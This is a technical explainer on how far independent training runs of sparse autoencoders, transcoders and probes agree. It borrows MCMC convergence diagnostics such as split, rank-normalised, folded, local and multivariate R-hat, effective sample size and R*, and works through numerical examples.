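# Multi-run convergence diagnostics for sparse autoencoders, probes and transcoders

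## The tools, their training and what convergence means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network computes with them. At every layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. Most tools for interpreting these vectors are small models that researchers train. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the main kinds: sparse autoencoders and transcoders, directions such as probes, and separate models that describe activations in natural language. Some research groups train and release large collections of these tools. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for example, provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. A multi-run convergence diagnostic checks whether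 such training has settled by repeating it with different random choices and measuring how closely the results agree.

A flat error curve is the usual sign that training has finished, but the curve for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild activations from a few active units, can flatten long before separate runs learn similar directions. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, an epoch being one pass through the data. At about that point, the directions learned from two different random seeds resembled each other no more than random directions do. The resemblance kept growing for over 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, on a scale where 1 means that every direction has an exact counterpart and unrelated random sets score about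 0.30. Larger SAEs on real language models also differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a longer vector z, with one entry for each unit, or latent, of the SAE. The decoder adds up one fixed direction per latent, each scaled by its entry in z, and so produces a reconstruction x̂:

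z = S(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

Here E and D are matrices of weights, e and d are vectors of constants (biases), and S is a rule that makes z sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Row i of E is the direction that latent i reads from the input, and column i of D is the direction it writes to the output. The columns of D form the dictionary. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained had 36 times as many latents as the input had dimensions. If all of these latents could be active at once, rebuilding the input would be trivial. The sparsity rule forces the SAE to rebuild each input as the sum of a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction then represents one recognisable concept, which individual neurons often do not.

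Two sparsity rules will come up repeatedly. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. That alone does not make z sparse enough, so the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, includes a penalty on the total activation:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, and λ weights this penalty against the error. The TopK rule keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) preferred TopK because it fixes the number of active latents directly and doesn't shrink every positive activation towards zero, as the penalty does. One of their SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 has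 131,072 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. Some latents "die" during training, meaning they stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE and a different training target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to imitate an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes one token's vector at a time. The transcoder takes the MLP's input x and tries to match its output:

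loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, while a transcoder describes a step of computation. This makes transcoders well suited to tracing how a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one. That contribution is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the text. The transcoder described above is a per-layer transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders as jointly trained to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLPs.

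A probe is much simpler. A researcher picks a property, labels a set of texts by whether they have it, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the activations. The common linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where p is the predicted probability of "yes", w is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], with y equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Gao and colleagues used probes to test their SAEs: for each of 61 labelled datasets they fitted a one-dimensional probe to every latent in turn and recorded the best score, to see whether some latent tracked the property. The labels fix in advance what a probe is for. No labels fix which directions an SAE or a transcoder should learn, and that freedom gives independent runs room to differ.

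### What a seed controls

All this training begins with random choices. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so the same seed reproduces the same choices. In SAE training, these choices include the starting weights, the order of the data and sometimes which data the researcher samples. Gao and colleagues drew their decoder directions uniformly at random and initially gave each encoder the same direction as its decoder, but the two directions diverge during training.

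"Another seed" can thus mean different experiments. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and gave their SAEs the same data in the same order. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares the effects of changing the starting weights and changing the data order. It counts a latent as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of some latent in the other run (cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones). Between runs with different starting weights, the shared fraction rose during training and reached 0.198 after about 200 million activations. Between two runs with identical starting weights but different data order, it fell to 0.300, so changing the data order alone left most latents unshared at this strict threshold.

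Trained features can also depend on their starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that transcoder features that do not align with a single MLP neuron stay closer to their random initial values and vary more between training runs than features that do.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Bayesian statisticians met a version of this problem decades earlier. They describe their knowledge of an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. For most realistic models, they cannot calculate the distribution's averages and intervals directly, but they can usually calculate how much more probable one value is than another. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses these comparisons to draw samples. In its simplest form, the algorithm proposes a small random step from the current value. If the new value is more probable, the algorithm moves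 there. If the new value is less probable, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the current value's, and otherwise stays put. The resulting sequence of values is called a chain, and the distribution it should reproduce is called the target distribution. In the long run, the share of draws in any region approaches that region's probability under the target.

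Statisticians discard the early draws, called the warm-up, because they reflect the arbitrary starting value more than the target. It is hard to know how long the warm-up should last. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, point out that one can usually prove convergence for an infinite number of draws, but guarantees for a finite number are rare and the behaviour in practice "can be almost arbitrarily bad".

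A chain that has failed to converge can look as if it has converged. Suppose the target has two equal peaks, at −5 and +5, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The probability density halfway between them is about seven millionths of its height at either peak. A chain that starts near −5 and takes steps of about half a unit will almost certainly not cross in several thousand draws. Its values vary around −5 with no trend, and its average settles close to −5, although the true average is 0, so the second peak can't be detected from this chain alone. Vehtari and colleagues show two chains that each look stable alone but, side by side, plainly occupy different regions. They also show two chains that cover the same range overall while both are still drifting.

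The remedy is to start several chains from widely scattered points and compare the variation between chains with the variation within each one. If the chains differ by more than the variation within them would explain, at least one has not converged. R-hat is the most common way to quantify this comparison.

### Four meanings of "converged"

Before anyone can carry this check over to SAEs, the word "converged" needs splitting up, because people who train networks use it for at least four conditions:

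1. Loss convergence: the loss has stopped falling.
2. Weight convergence: the weights fluctuate around a fixed level.
3. Functional agreement: independent runs compute the same function, giving the same output for the same input.
4. Latent agreement: independent runs contain the same latents, in whatever order.

Loss and weight convergence are properties of a single run. Functional and latent agreement need at least two runs to check.

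Gao and colleagues use training "to convergence" to mean training until the loss converges within some small tolerance. Even this can take a lot of compute. The number of tokens they needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6 or 0.65, and they lacked the compute to train their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, that far. They also note that the latents are the important product of SAE training, whereas people typically care only about a language model's predictions. A low loss is therefore weaker evidence of quality for an SAE than for the language model it is trained on. For example, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every input perfectly by using a separate latent for each, but its latents would reveal no structure.

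A run can reach loss convergence without weight convergence, as in Liu's experiment. Agreement between the decoders of different runs kept rising long after the loss had flattened, and because that score depends only on the decoder weights, the weights must still have been changing. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They tracked seven SAE variants on the language model Pythia-160M, and for one of them, BatchTopK, agreement between runs was still rising when training ended at about 250,000 steps. Agreement can also fall with further training, as it did between their ReLU SAEs on synthetic data, from a peak of 0.72 to 0.63.

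Two training runs can both converge and still end with different weights. Suppose an SAE has one ReLU latent, no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder start out pointing in the same direction. The data consists of two equally frequent inputs, a unit vector u and its opposite −u. The latent can be active for only one of these inputs, because a ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the starting direction is closer to u, training aligns it with u, and the SAE then reconstructs u exactly and outputs zero for −u. If the starting direction is closer to −u, the result is the reverse. Both runs end with a mean squared error of one half and weights that no longer change, but they give different outputs for every input in the data. They are like two chains sitting on two different peaks, and they show that equal losses do not establish functional agreement. The same can happen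 with real SAEs because, as Paulo and Belrose note, their loss has many local optima, which are points where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

Functional agreement does not imply latent agreement. Suppose that all inputs lie in a narrow wedge of a plane, and that an SAE has two latents, both of which can be active at once. Any two directions that enclose the wedge can reconstruct every input exactly with positive activations. Two runs can therefore learn different pairs of directions and compute the same function on the data without sharing a latent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports something close to this in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and singled out the latents that reappeared in almost none of the other runs. These latents spanned a lower-dimensional subspace of activation space that was much the same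 from run to run, and switching them off barely changed the reconstruction. The runs seem to have divided up a shared subspace in different ways. Their functional agreement was only approximate, as it always is between trained SAEs.

Spare capacity has a similar effect. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data built from 80 true features. The SAEs scored 0.95 out of 1 for recovering the true features but only 0.77 for agreeing with one another, because the extra latents allowed several comparably good ways of representing the same feature.

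A measure of latent agreement should ignore differences that don't change the features. For example, Paulo and Belrose note that shuffling an SAE's latents, moving each encoder row together with its decoder column, changes the weights but leaves the function and the features the same. Song and colleagues also allow for rescaling, and count two dictionaries A and A′ as equivalent if A′ = APD, where P reorders the columns and D (a diagonal matrix, not the decoder) rescales or flips them. This criterion compares only decoder directions, so it is weaker than one that also requires the encoders to agree. Functional agreement follows if encoders, decoders and biases all match up to reordering, but it may not if only the decoders match. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raised decoder agreement while agreement in activations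 and function lagged behind. A probe has a single direction, so latent agreement between probes means that independent runs arrive at the same w.

Small dictionaries can come close to latent agreement. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 470 of 512 latents (91.8%) had a match in a run with another seed, compared with 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768 latents. Even full agreement would not show that the latents are faithful to the model, and Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can support plausible but wrong explanations.

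### How far chains and runs are alike

An MCMC chain and a training run both start at an arbitrary point and move in small steps that depend partly on chance. Either can settle into one region without any internal sign that others exist, so it is informative to compare several chains or runs. Vehtari and colleagues recommend scattered starting points because chains that all start close together may agree only because they have not had the chance to diverge. SAE runs that share their starting weights may agree for the same reason.

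Samplers and optimisers have different purposes, however. A sampler should visit each region of the target distribution in proportion to its probability, so a chain that came to rest at the most probable point would have failed. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, should reach one good point and succeeds if it settles there. The variation within a chain is therefore part of the answer, since it measures how uncertain the unknown quantity is. The variation within a training run comes mostly from the training procedure. Each step uses a small random batch of data, and with a constant learning rate (the setting for the size of the steps), such as Gao and colleagues used, the batches keep moving the weights. Lowering the learning rate reduces that variation without bringing two runs any closer together.

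Disagreement between runs also means something different for SAEs than for MCMC. All the chains in an MCMC analysis have the same target distribution, so chains that persistently disagree cannot all be right. Two SAE runs can reach different solutions with equally low loss, and both then meet the training objective equally well. Their disagreement is a failure only if the latents are also expected to reflect properties of the model rather than the random seed, which is not part of the training objective.

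A parameter in a statistical model usually means the same thing in every chain, so one can compare its values directly. But latent 17 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 17 in another, so researchers must match the latents before comparing them. Repeating SAE training also takes more compute than running another chain. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains by default because most computers can run them in parallel with no increase in computation time. A single training run of Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE used 40 billion tokens.

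## Computing R-hat and choosing a version

R-hat compares chains on one number at a time, usually a parameter of the statistical model. It is roughly the standard deviation of the pooled draws from all chains divided by the typical standard deviation within a chain, so a value near 1 means the chains agree on that number. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced the statistic in 1992. Several versions now exist, and they can detect different kinds of disagreement.

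### From B and W to R-hat

Take M chains of N draws each. Write x̄ₘ for the mean of chain m, sₘ² for the variance of its draws, and x̄ for the average of the M chain means. The within-chain variance W and the between-chain variance B are

W = (s₁² + … + s_M²) / M

B = ((x̄₁ − x̄)² + … + (x̄_M − x̄)²) / (M − 1)

R-hat compares two estimates of σ², the variance of the target distribution. One of them is W, which tends to be too low. A chain that lingers in one region pulls its own mean towards that region, and sₘ² measures only distances from that mean. Vats and Knudson (2020), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, give the exact relation for a stationary chain, one whose distribution no longer depends on where it started:

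E[sₘ²] = N/(N − 1) × (σ² − Var(x̄ₘ))

Here E[sₘ²] is the average of sₘ² over many repetitions of the chain, and Var(x̄ₘ) is the variance of the chain's mean over the same repetitions. Solving for σ² gives

σ² = (N − 1)/N × E[sₘ²] + Var(x̄ₘ)

The M chains are themselves repetitions, so W estimates E[sₘ²] and B estimates Var(x̄ₘ). Putting them in gives the other estimate of σ², here called V, and R-hat is the square root of the ratio:

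V = (N − 1)/N × W + B

R-hat = √(V/W) = √((N − 1)/N + B/W)

With 1,000 draws per chain, (N − 1)/N is 0.999, so R-hat is very close to √(1 + B/W). If the starting points are more widely scattered than the target distribution, V at first overestimates the target variance σ² and W underestimates it. Both approach σ² as the chains get longer, and R-hat falls towards 1. R-hat can be slightly below 1 when the chain means nearly coincide.

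Many sources multiply B by N, then divide by N when they compute V. One example is *Posterior Analysis*, a chapter in the manual for the Bayesian modelling program Stan. R-hat is the same either way, but B in one source may be N times as large as in another.

For a worked example, suppose that four chains each have a variance of 1. Three have a mean of 0 and the fourth has a mean of 1, a full standard deviation away. The average of the means is 0.25, so

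B = (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 3 = 0.25

and R-hat is √1.25, or about 1.12. If the fourth chain's mean is 0.5 instead, B falls to 0.0625 and R-hat to about 1.03. A threshold of 1.1, long the usual choice, rejects the full shift and accepts the half shift. A threshold of 1.01 rejects both.

More generally, one chain out of M that is off by δ standard deviations gives B/W = δ²/M. Halving the shift cuts B/W to a quarter, so R-hat responds weakly to small shifts. Extra chains also reduce the effect of a single bad one on R-hat. Among 16 chains, one that is off by one standard deviation gives an R-hat of only 1.03.

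### Splitting the chains

Classic R-hat, the version described so far, can miss a chain that is still drifting, because that chain can have the same mean as the others. Suppose one chain rises steadily from −2 to 2 while another falls from 2 to −2, each with random noise of variance 1 around its trend. Both means are 0, so B is 0 and classic R-hat is 1. Split R-hat cuts every chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains. The four halves have means of −1, 1, 1 and −1, so B is 4/3. The trend covers two units within each half, which adds 1/3 to the noise variance, so W is also 4/3 and split R-hat is √2, or about 1.41. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) illustrates the same effect with simulated chains whose trends mirror each other.

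Vehtari and colleagues measured how strong a trend has to be before split R-hat exceeds a given threshold. They gave four chains the same linear trend, so that comparing whole chains would not reveal the problem. Split R-hat detected trends that accounted for at least 2% of the total variance with a threshold of 1.01, but the trend had to account for 30% with a threshold of 1.1.

Splitting changes R-hat slightly in the earlier example, because the shifted chain becomes two of eight half-chains. R-hat is then 1.10 for the full shift and still about 1.03 for the half shift. Simulations by Vehtari and colleagues match this arithmetic. When one chain in four is shifted, a threshold of 1.1 detects it only if the shift is about a full standard deviation, while 1.01 detects a shift of about a third of a standard deviation.

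The classic version needs only running totals from each chain. Monitoring split R-hat during sampling requires storing earlier draws, because the midpoint of a chain moves as the chain grows. *The high cost of split R-hat*, a blog post, questions whether the benefit justifies the extra storage for NUTS (the No-U-Turn Sampler, which Stan uses), because its author has never seen NUTS produce a failure that only splitting reveals. This may not hold for samplers that move more slowly.

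### Checking what the software reports

Two packages can give different values of R-hat for the same draws. TensorFlow Probability's R-hat function, *potential scale reduction*, makes splitting optional. The R package coda still uses Gelman and Rubin's original formula, according to Vats and Knudson. That formula includes extra corrections for small samples, which raise the result somewhat.

A more serious confusion is whether R-hat includes the square root. In the original notation, R-hat was the ratio of the variances, and the value to report was √R-hat. Later authors moved the square root into the definition, but not everyone did. For example, the documentation of BlackJAX, a Python library of samplers, gives the formula as V/W. A squared value of 1.1 corresponds to an ordinary R-hat of about 1.05, and a squared value of 1.02 to about 1.01. Applying the usual thresholds to squared values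 will therefore reject chains that should pass. Taking the square root of a value that is already an ordinary R-hat lets bad chains through.

Documentation does not always match the code, so testing the function on artificial data is safer. Four very long chains of independent draws, with means of 0, 0, 0 and 1 and a variance of 1, should give an R-hat of about 1.12, or 1.10 with splitting. A result near 1.25, or 1.21 with splitting, means that the function returns R-hat squared.

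### The link to effective sample size

Successive draws in a chain resemble one another, so 1,000 of them usually carry less information than 1,000 independent draws would. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well. If one chain is worth n independent draws, the variance of its mean is σ²/n. B estimates the variance of the chain means and W estimates σ², so W/B estimates n. Vats and Knudson write the same relation for the total ESS of all M chains:

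R-hat ≈ √(1 + M/ESS)

An R-hat of 1.1 means that B/W is 0.21, which corresponds to about 5 independent draws per chain. An R-hat of 1.01 means that B/W is 0.0201, or about 50 draws per chain. The Monte Carlo standard error, the usual measure of error in an estimated mean, is σ/√ESS, where σ is the standard deviation of the target. Four chains with an R-hat of 1.1 have an ESS of about 19, so the standard error is 23% of σ. With an R-hat of 1.01, the ESS is about 200 and the standard error is 7% of σ.

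Vats and Knudson conclude that an R-hat threshold of 1.1 is much too high. Yet it was the most common choice in their random sample of 100 papers that cited Gelman and Rubin in 2017. Of these, 43 used 1.1, another 10 used an even higher threshold, and 12 used 1.01. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) still gives a tolerance of 10% as its example of a common criterion.

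Stricter thresholds can take much longer to meet. In *DESI Strong Lens Foundry V*, Huang, Álvarez-García and colleagues (2025) modelled galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant galaxies, and accepted any R-hat below 1.1. For one galaxy, they tested how low they could get R-hat. A sampling stage of almost 12 hours brought it below 1.01 for every parameter, and they estimate that stopping at 1.1 would have cut the total running time by a factor of ten.

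W/B is only a rough estimate of the number of independent draws. With four chains, B depends on four chain means, and in long runs its standard deviation is about 80% of its expected value, so R-hat can be close to 1 by chance. In an example by Vats and Knudson, three chains sampled a bell-shaped distribution with fairly heavy tails for 150 steps each, including 75 warm-up steps at the start. R-hat was 1.0053, but the distribution estimated from the draws was far from the true one.

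They compute several means from each chain instead of one. They cut every chain into a batches of b consecutive draws, compute all the batch means, and multiply the variance of these means by b. This estimates N × Var(x̄ₘ), as NB does, but from aM means instead of M. They then repeat the calculation with batches a third as long and subtract the result from twice the first estimate, which makes the final estimate err on the high side. With four chains of 1,024 draws and batches of 32, the final estimate has about one fourteenth of the variance of NB. The method even works with a single chain, though it still can't provide information about regions that chain never visited.

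One can also estimate the ESS from autocorrelations. The autocorrelation ρₜ is the correlation between draws that lie t steps apart, and

ESS = MN / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

If ρₜ is 0.3 to the power t, the bracket adds up to 1.86, and 4,000 draws are worth about 2,150 independent ones. Estimates at long distances are mostly noise, so software cuts the sum off once neighbouring pairs of terms no longer add up to something positive. Vehtari and colleagues build the disagreement between chains into each ρₜ:

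ρₜ = 1 − (W − average of sₘ²ρₜ,ₘ) / V

Here ρₜ,ₘ is the autocorrelation within chain m at lag t. When chains disagree, V is larger than W, so ρₜ stays high at every lag and the ESS drops sharply. For chains stuck on separate peaks, the ESS is close to the number of peaks found.

When chains disagree, software that computes an ESS for each chain and adds them up gives much more optimistic results. This could explain a mismatch in the galaxy models. Huang and colleagues ran 16 chains for one galaxy and report that every R-hat was below 1.08. If the largest was close to 1.08, the formula above gives an ESS of about 100 for that parameter, but they report roughly 10,000 or more for every galaxy.

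### Two failures that prompted a redesign

Vehtari and colleagues originally planned to write up how Stan computed R-hat. The plan changed when Aki Vehtari "broke R-hat" and the group had to repair it, according to *maybe its time to let the old ways die* (2019), a blog post by a member of the group.

Their demonstration simulates four chains of 1,000 normally distributed draws, with a correlation of 0.3 between consecutive draws, and repeats every simulation 1,000 times. In one scenario, three chains have the correct variance and the fourth has a third of that variance, as if it had failed to explore the tails. Split R-hat stayed close to 1 because all four chains had the same mean, and R-hat detects only differences between means.

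In another scenario, Vehtari and colleagues used the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and moved one of the four chains two units to the right. R-hat again stayed close to 1, though it would have caught the shift if the variance had been finite and of ordinary size. A single draw at 600 is not unusual among 1,000 Cauchy draws, and it adds about 360 to the variance of its chain and 90 to W, while the shift adds only 1 to B. In both scenarios, R-hat was well under 1.1 in every repeat, as it was in control simulations with nothing wrong.

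### Rank-normalisation and folding

Replacing the draws by their ranks deals with the heavy tails, since the largest draw has the same rank whether it is 6 or 600. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pool the draws from all chains and rank them from 1 to S, where S = MN. Tied draws share their average rank.
2. Turn each rank r into z = Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8) / (S + 1/4)), where Φ⁻¹ gives the value below which a standard bell curve has the stated share of its area.
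3. Put the z values back into their chains, in the original order.
4. Compute split R-hat from the z values.

Vehtari and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the 1/4. The formula by Gunnar Blom that they cite has a plus sign, which is needed to treat the highest and lowest ranks alike.

Suppose one chain contains the draws 0.2 and 1.1, and another contains 0.7 and 950. Ranked together, the draws have ranks 1 and 3 in the first chain and 2 and 4 in the second. The z values are −1.05 and 0.30 in the first chain and −0.30 and 1.05 in the second, so the draw of 950 no longer dominates the variance. For draws that already follow a bell curve, this version gives nearly the same result as split R-hat. It also gives the same result for a variable and its logarithm, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the draws.

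Ranks do not solve the problem of unequal variances, because a chain that stays too close to the centre has too many middling ranks but still has an average rank in the middle. Folding turns this difference in spread into a difference in means. It replaces each draw x with |x − median|, its distance from the median of all the pooled draws, and then applies the same four steps to the distances. If a chain follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the average distance is 0.80. With a third of that variance, it is 0.46. The chain means now differ, which increases B.

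The recommended R-hat is the larger of the values computed from the original draws and the folded draws. It detected both of the failures described above. Its sensitivity again depends on the threshold. In further simulations, folded R-hat exceeded 1.01 when one chain's standard deviation was less than three quarters of the others', but exceeded 1.1 only when that standard deviation was less than a quarter of the others'.

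### Four chains, 1.01 and 400

Vehtari and colleagues advise running at least four chains and require an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. Gelman and Rubin originally interpreted R-hat as the factor by which the spread of the draws might still shrink if the chains ran for ever, so at a value of 1.1 there seemed to be little left to gain from longer runs. Vehtari and colleagues argue for abandoning the 1.1 threshold partly because the variance between chains does not always decline steadily. The early draws can pull all the chains towards the centre of the distribution before later draws spread them out again. R-hat then falls below 1.1 long before convergence, and they found that it fell below 1.01 too early much less often.

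The figure of 400 effective draws comes from splitting four chains into eight halves and requiring about 50 effective draws in each, which they consider the minimum for reliable estimates of variances and autocorrelations. With 400 effective draws, the Monte Carlo standard error of a mean is also only 5% of the standard deviation.

The two kinds of effective sample size (ESS) are bulk-ESS and tail-ESS. Bulk-ESS uses the rank-normalised draws and describes how well the chains have sampled the centre of the distribution. Tail-ESS is the smaller of two ESS values, one for the 5% quantile (the value that 5% of the draws lie below) and one for the 95% quantile. Each value is computed from yes-or-no records of whether each draw lies below that quantile. Tail-ESS matters to anyone who reports an interval, because chains often sample the tails less efficiently than the centre.

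All these numbers are rules of thumb from experience and simulation, and Vehtari and colleagues advise adapting them to the application. They also recommend plotting a histogram of the pooled ranks for each chain, which should be flat if the chains agree. In one of their examples, a chain is off by half a standard deviation and R-hat is only 1.05, but that chain's histogram is plainly lopsided.

### Local R-hat: agreement at each quantile

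The rank-normalised and folded versions of R-hat still compare averages, so they can miss differences in the shape of the chains' distributions. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, constructed an example in which three chains follow a highly skewed exponential distribution and a fourth follows a uniform one, but all four have the same average and the same average distance from the median. Neither the traditional nor the rank-normalised R-hat detected the difference in their simulations. They acknowledge that such cases may never occur in practice.

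Moins and colleagues' version of R-hat compares the chains at a chosen value x. It replaces each draw with 1 if it is at most x and with 0 otherwise, then computes R-hat from the ones and zeros. Chain m then has mean Fₘ(x), the share of its draws at or below x, and variance Fₘ(x)(1 − Fₘ(x)). The between-chain variance is the variance of these shares, which they compute by dividing by M instead of M − 1.

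Suppose we run four chains. In each of the first three, half the draws are at or below x, and in the fourth, a quarter are. The variance of these four shares is 0.0117, and the average variance within a chain is 0.234. Their ratio is 0.05, so the local R-hat at x is √1.05, or about 1.025.

Repeating the calculation across the range of x produces a curve that shows where the chains disagree. Its maximum, R-hat-infinity, summarizes the curve in one number. With unlimited draws, R-hat-infinity equals 1 only if all the chains have the same distribution. It also works for heavy-tailed distributions, because ones and zeros always have a finite variance. Evaluating the curve at every draw is most accurate, but using a subset of the draws is often nearly as accurate.

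This construction also gives the choice of threshold a statistical basis. If the M chains agree at x, then ESS(x) × (R-hat(x)² − 1) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, where ESS(x) is the effective sample size of the ones and zeros. The chance of a false alarm can be calculated from this distribution. For four chains and a threshold of 1.01, it is 80% with an ESS of 50, 57% with 100 and 4% with 400. The threshold of 1.01 and the ESS of 400, which Vehtari and colleagues chose largely from experience, therefore work well together, at least for four unsplit chains. A threshold of 1.01 makes little sense when the ESS is much lower.

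The threshold should also rise with the number of chains. At an ESS of 400, a threshold of 1.01 gives a 5% false-alarm rate for four chains, but 100 chains need a threshold of 1.14 for the same rate. R-hat-infinity needs a somewhat higher threshold because the largest value along the curve is more likely to be high by chance than the value at one fixed point. Moins and colleagues recommend 1.02 for four chains and 1.03 for eight chains, or for four chains split in half.

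### Several parameters at once

A combination of parameters can have a high R-hat even when each parameter's own R-hat is acceptable. Suppose that within each of four chains, two parameters each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. In one chain, the mean of one parameter is 0.5 too high and the mean of the other is 0.5 too low. Each parameter has an R-hat of 1.03. The difference between the two parameters has a variance of only 0.2 within each chain, and its mean is off by 1 in that one chain, so its R-hat is √(1 + 0.25/0.2) = 1.5.

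Stephen Brooks and Andrew Gelman proposed a multivariate R-hat in 1998 that finds the worst such combination automatically. Let C be the average covariance matrix within the chains (the table of variances and covariances of the parameters) and G the covariance matrix of the chain means. Then

multivariate R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + λ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of C⁻¹G. This eigenvalue is the largest ratio B/W that any weighted sum of the parameters can reach, and in the example it is 1.25.

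Vats and Knudson suspect that few people use this version because it relies on the worst combination. The result can be far larger than any individual R-hat, in which case sampling continues longer than necessary. There are also usually fewer chains than parameters, so G cannot describe variation in every direction. Inverting C requires more draws than parameters.

The formula also compares only means. Moins and colleagues simulated two chains with 200 draws of two parameters, which were uncorrelated in one chain and had a correlation of 0.9 in the other. In most of 100 repeats, the Brooks–Gelman statistic was between 1 and 1.01. Their local R-hat extends to several parameters by recording whether all of them lie below chosen values at once, and this version did detect the difference. But it is more sensitive to some directions of correlation than to others. Treating all directions equally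 takes 2^(d − 1) separate calculations for d parameters, and they did this for up to six parameters. For larger models, they suggest computing the ordinary local R-hat on a single number that depends on all the parameters, such as the log-likelihood.

### R*: predicting which chain a draw came from

If the chains agree, a draw contains no information about which chain produced it. Lambert and Vehtari (2020), in *R**, turn this into a test. They label every draw with the number of its chain and use a random 70% of the draws to train a classifier, which learns to predict the label from the values of all the parameters. They then measure its accuracy on the other 30% and multiply it by the number of chains:

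R* = M × accuracy

With four chains, guessing is right 25% of the time, so R* is 1 when the classifier does no better than guessing. An accuracy of 30% gives 1.2, and perfect accuracy gives 4. Lambert and Vehtari recommend trying two classifiers built from decision trees. Gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, work best when there are few parameters. Random forests, in which many separately trained trees vote, tend to do better when there are more.

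Their clearest example has four chains with 2,000 independent draws of two parameters. The parameters are uncorrelated in three chains and have a correlation of 0.9 in the fourth. Each parameter on its own has the same distribution in all four chains, so the rank-normalised R-hat was below 1.001 and every ESS was above 7,000. But R* averaged 1.14 with boosted trees and 1.27 with random forests.

R* was less necessary in a harder test with 250 correlated parameters. After 10,000 iterations per chain, every R-hat was below 1.01 while R* averaged 1.06. But more than half of the parameters had a bulk-ESS below 400, so a researcher who followed the usual advice to check for an ESS above 400 would have noticed the problem without R*. When Lambert and Vehtari rewrote the model in a form that is easier to sample, R* averaged 1.00 and every ESS exceeded 400.

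The main drawback is that R* is random. Both the split into training and test draws and the training itself vary between calculations. Lambert and Vehtari computed R* 100 times on the same data, in which one chain had a third of the standard deviation of the others. Although the chains clearly disagreed, four of the results were below 1 with 500 draws, while none were with 1,000 or more.

Drawing random labels from the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each chain gives a distribution of R* values without retraining the classifier many times. These values are lower than those from the basic procedure, averaging about 1.07 instead of 1.22 in one comparison, so the two should not be mixed. The calculation takes seconds for most of the models tested, and longer for those with tens of thousands of parameters.

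R* also loses sensitivity as the number of chains grows, but less than R-hat does. When one chain had a third of the standard deviation of the others, the median rank-normalised R-hat was below 1.01 with 16 or more chains, whereas R* stayed at or above 1.10 even with 32.

### Choosing a version

For a handful of chains, a sensible default is the larger of the rank-normalised and folded R-hat values, together with bulk-ESS and tail-ESS. The other versions are worth the extra work when the conclusion depends on something this default leaves out, such as a correlation between parameters. Nested R-hat is meant for large numbers of short chains instead. No version can rule out that all the chains are wrong in the same way. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for one class of samplers, R-hat can pass inaccurate simulations with high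 probability.

| Version | What it adds | Cost | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Compares the means of whole chains | Very low; running totals are enough | Live monitoring, when drift is unlikely |
| Split | Reveals drift within chains | Low, but needs stored draws | Draws with moderate tails, when only the mean matters |
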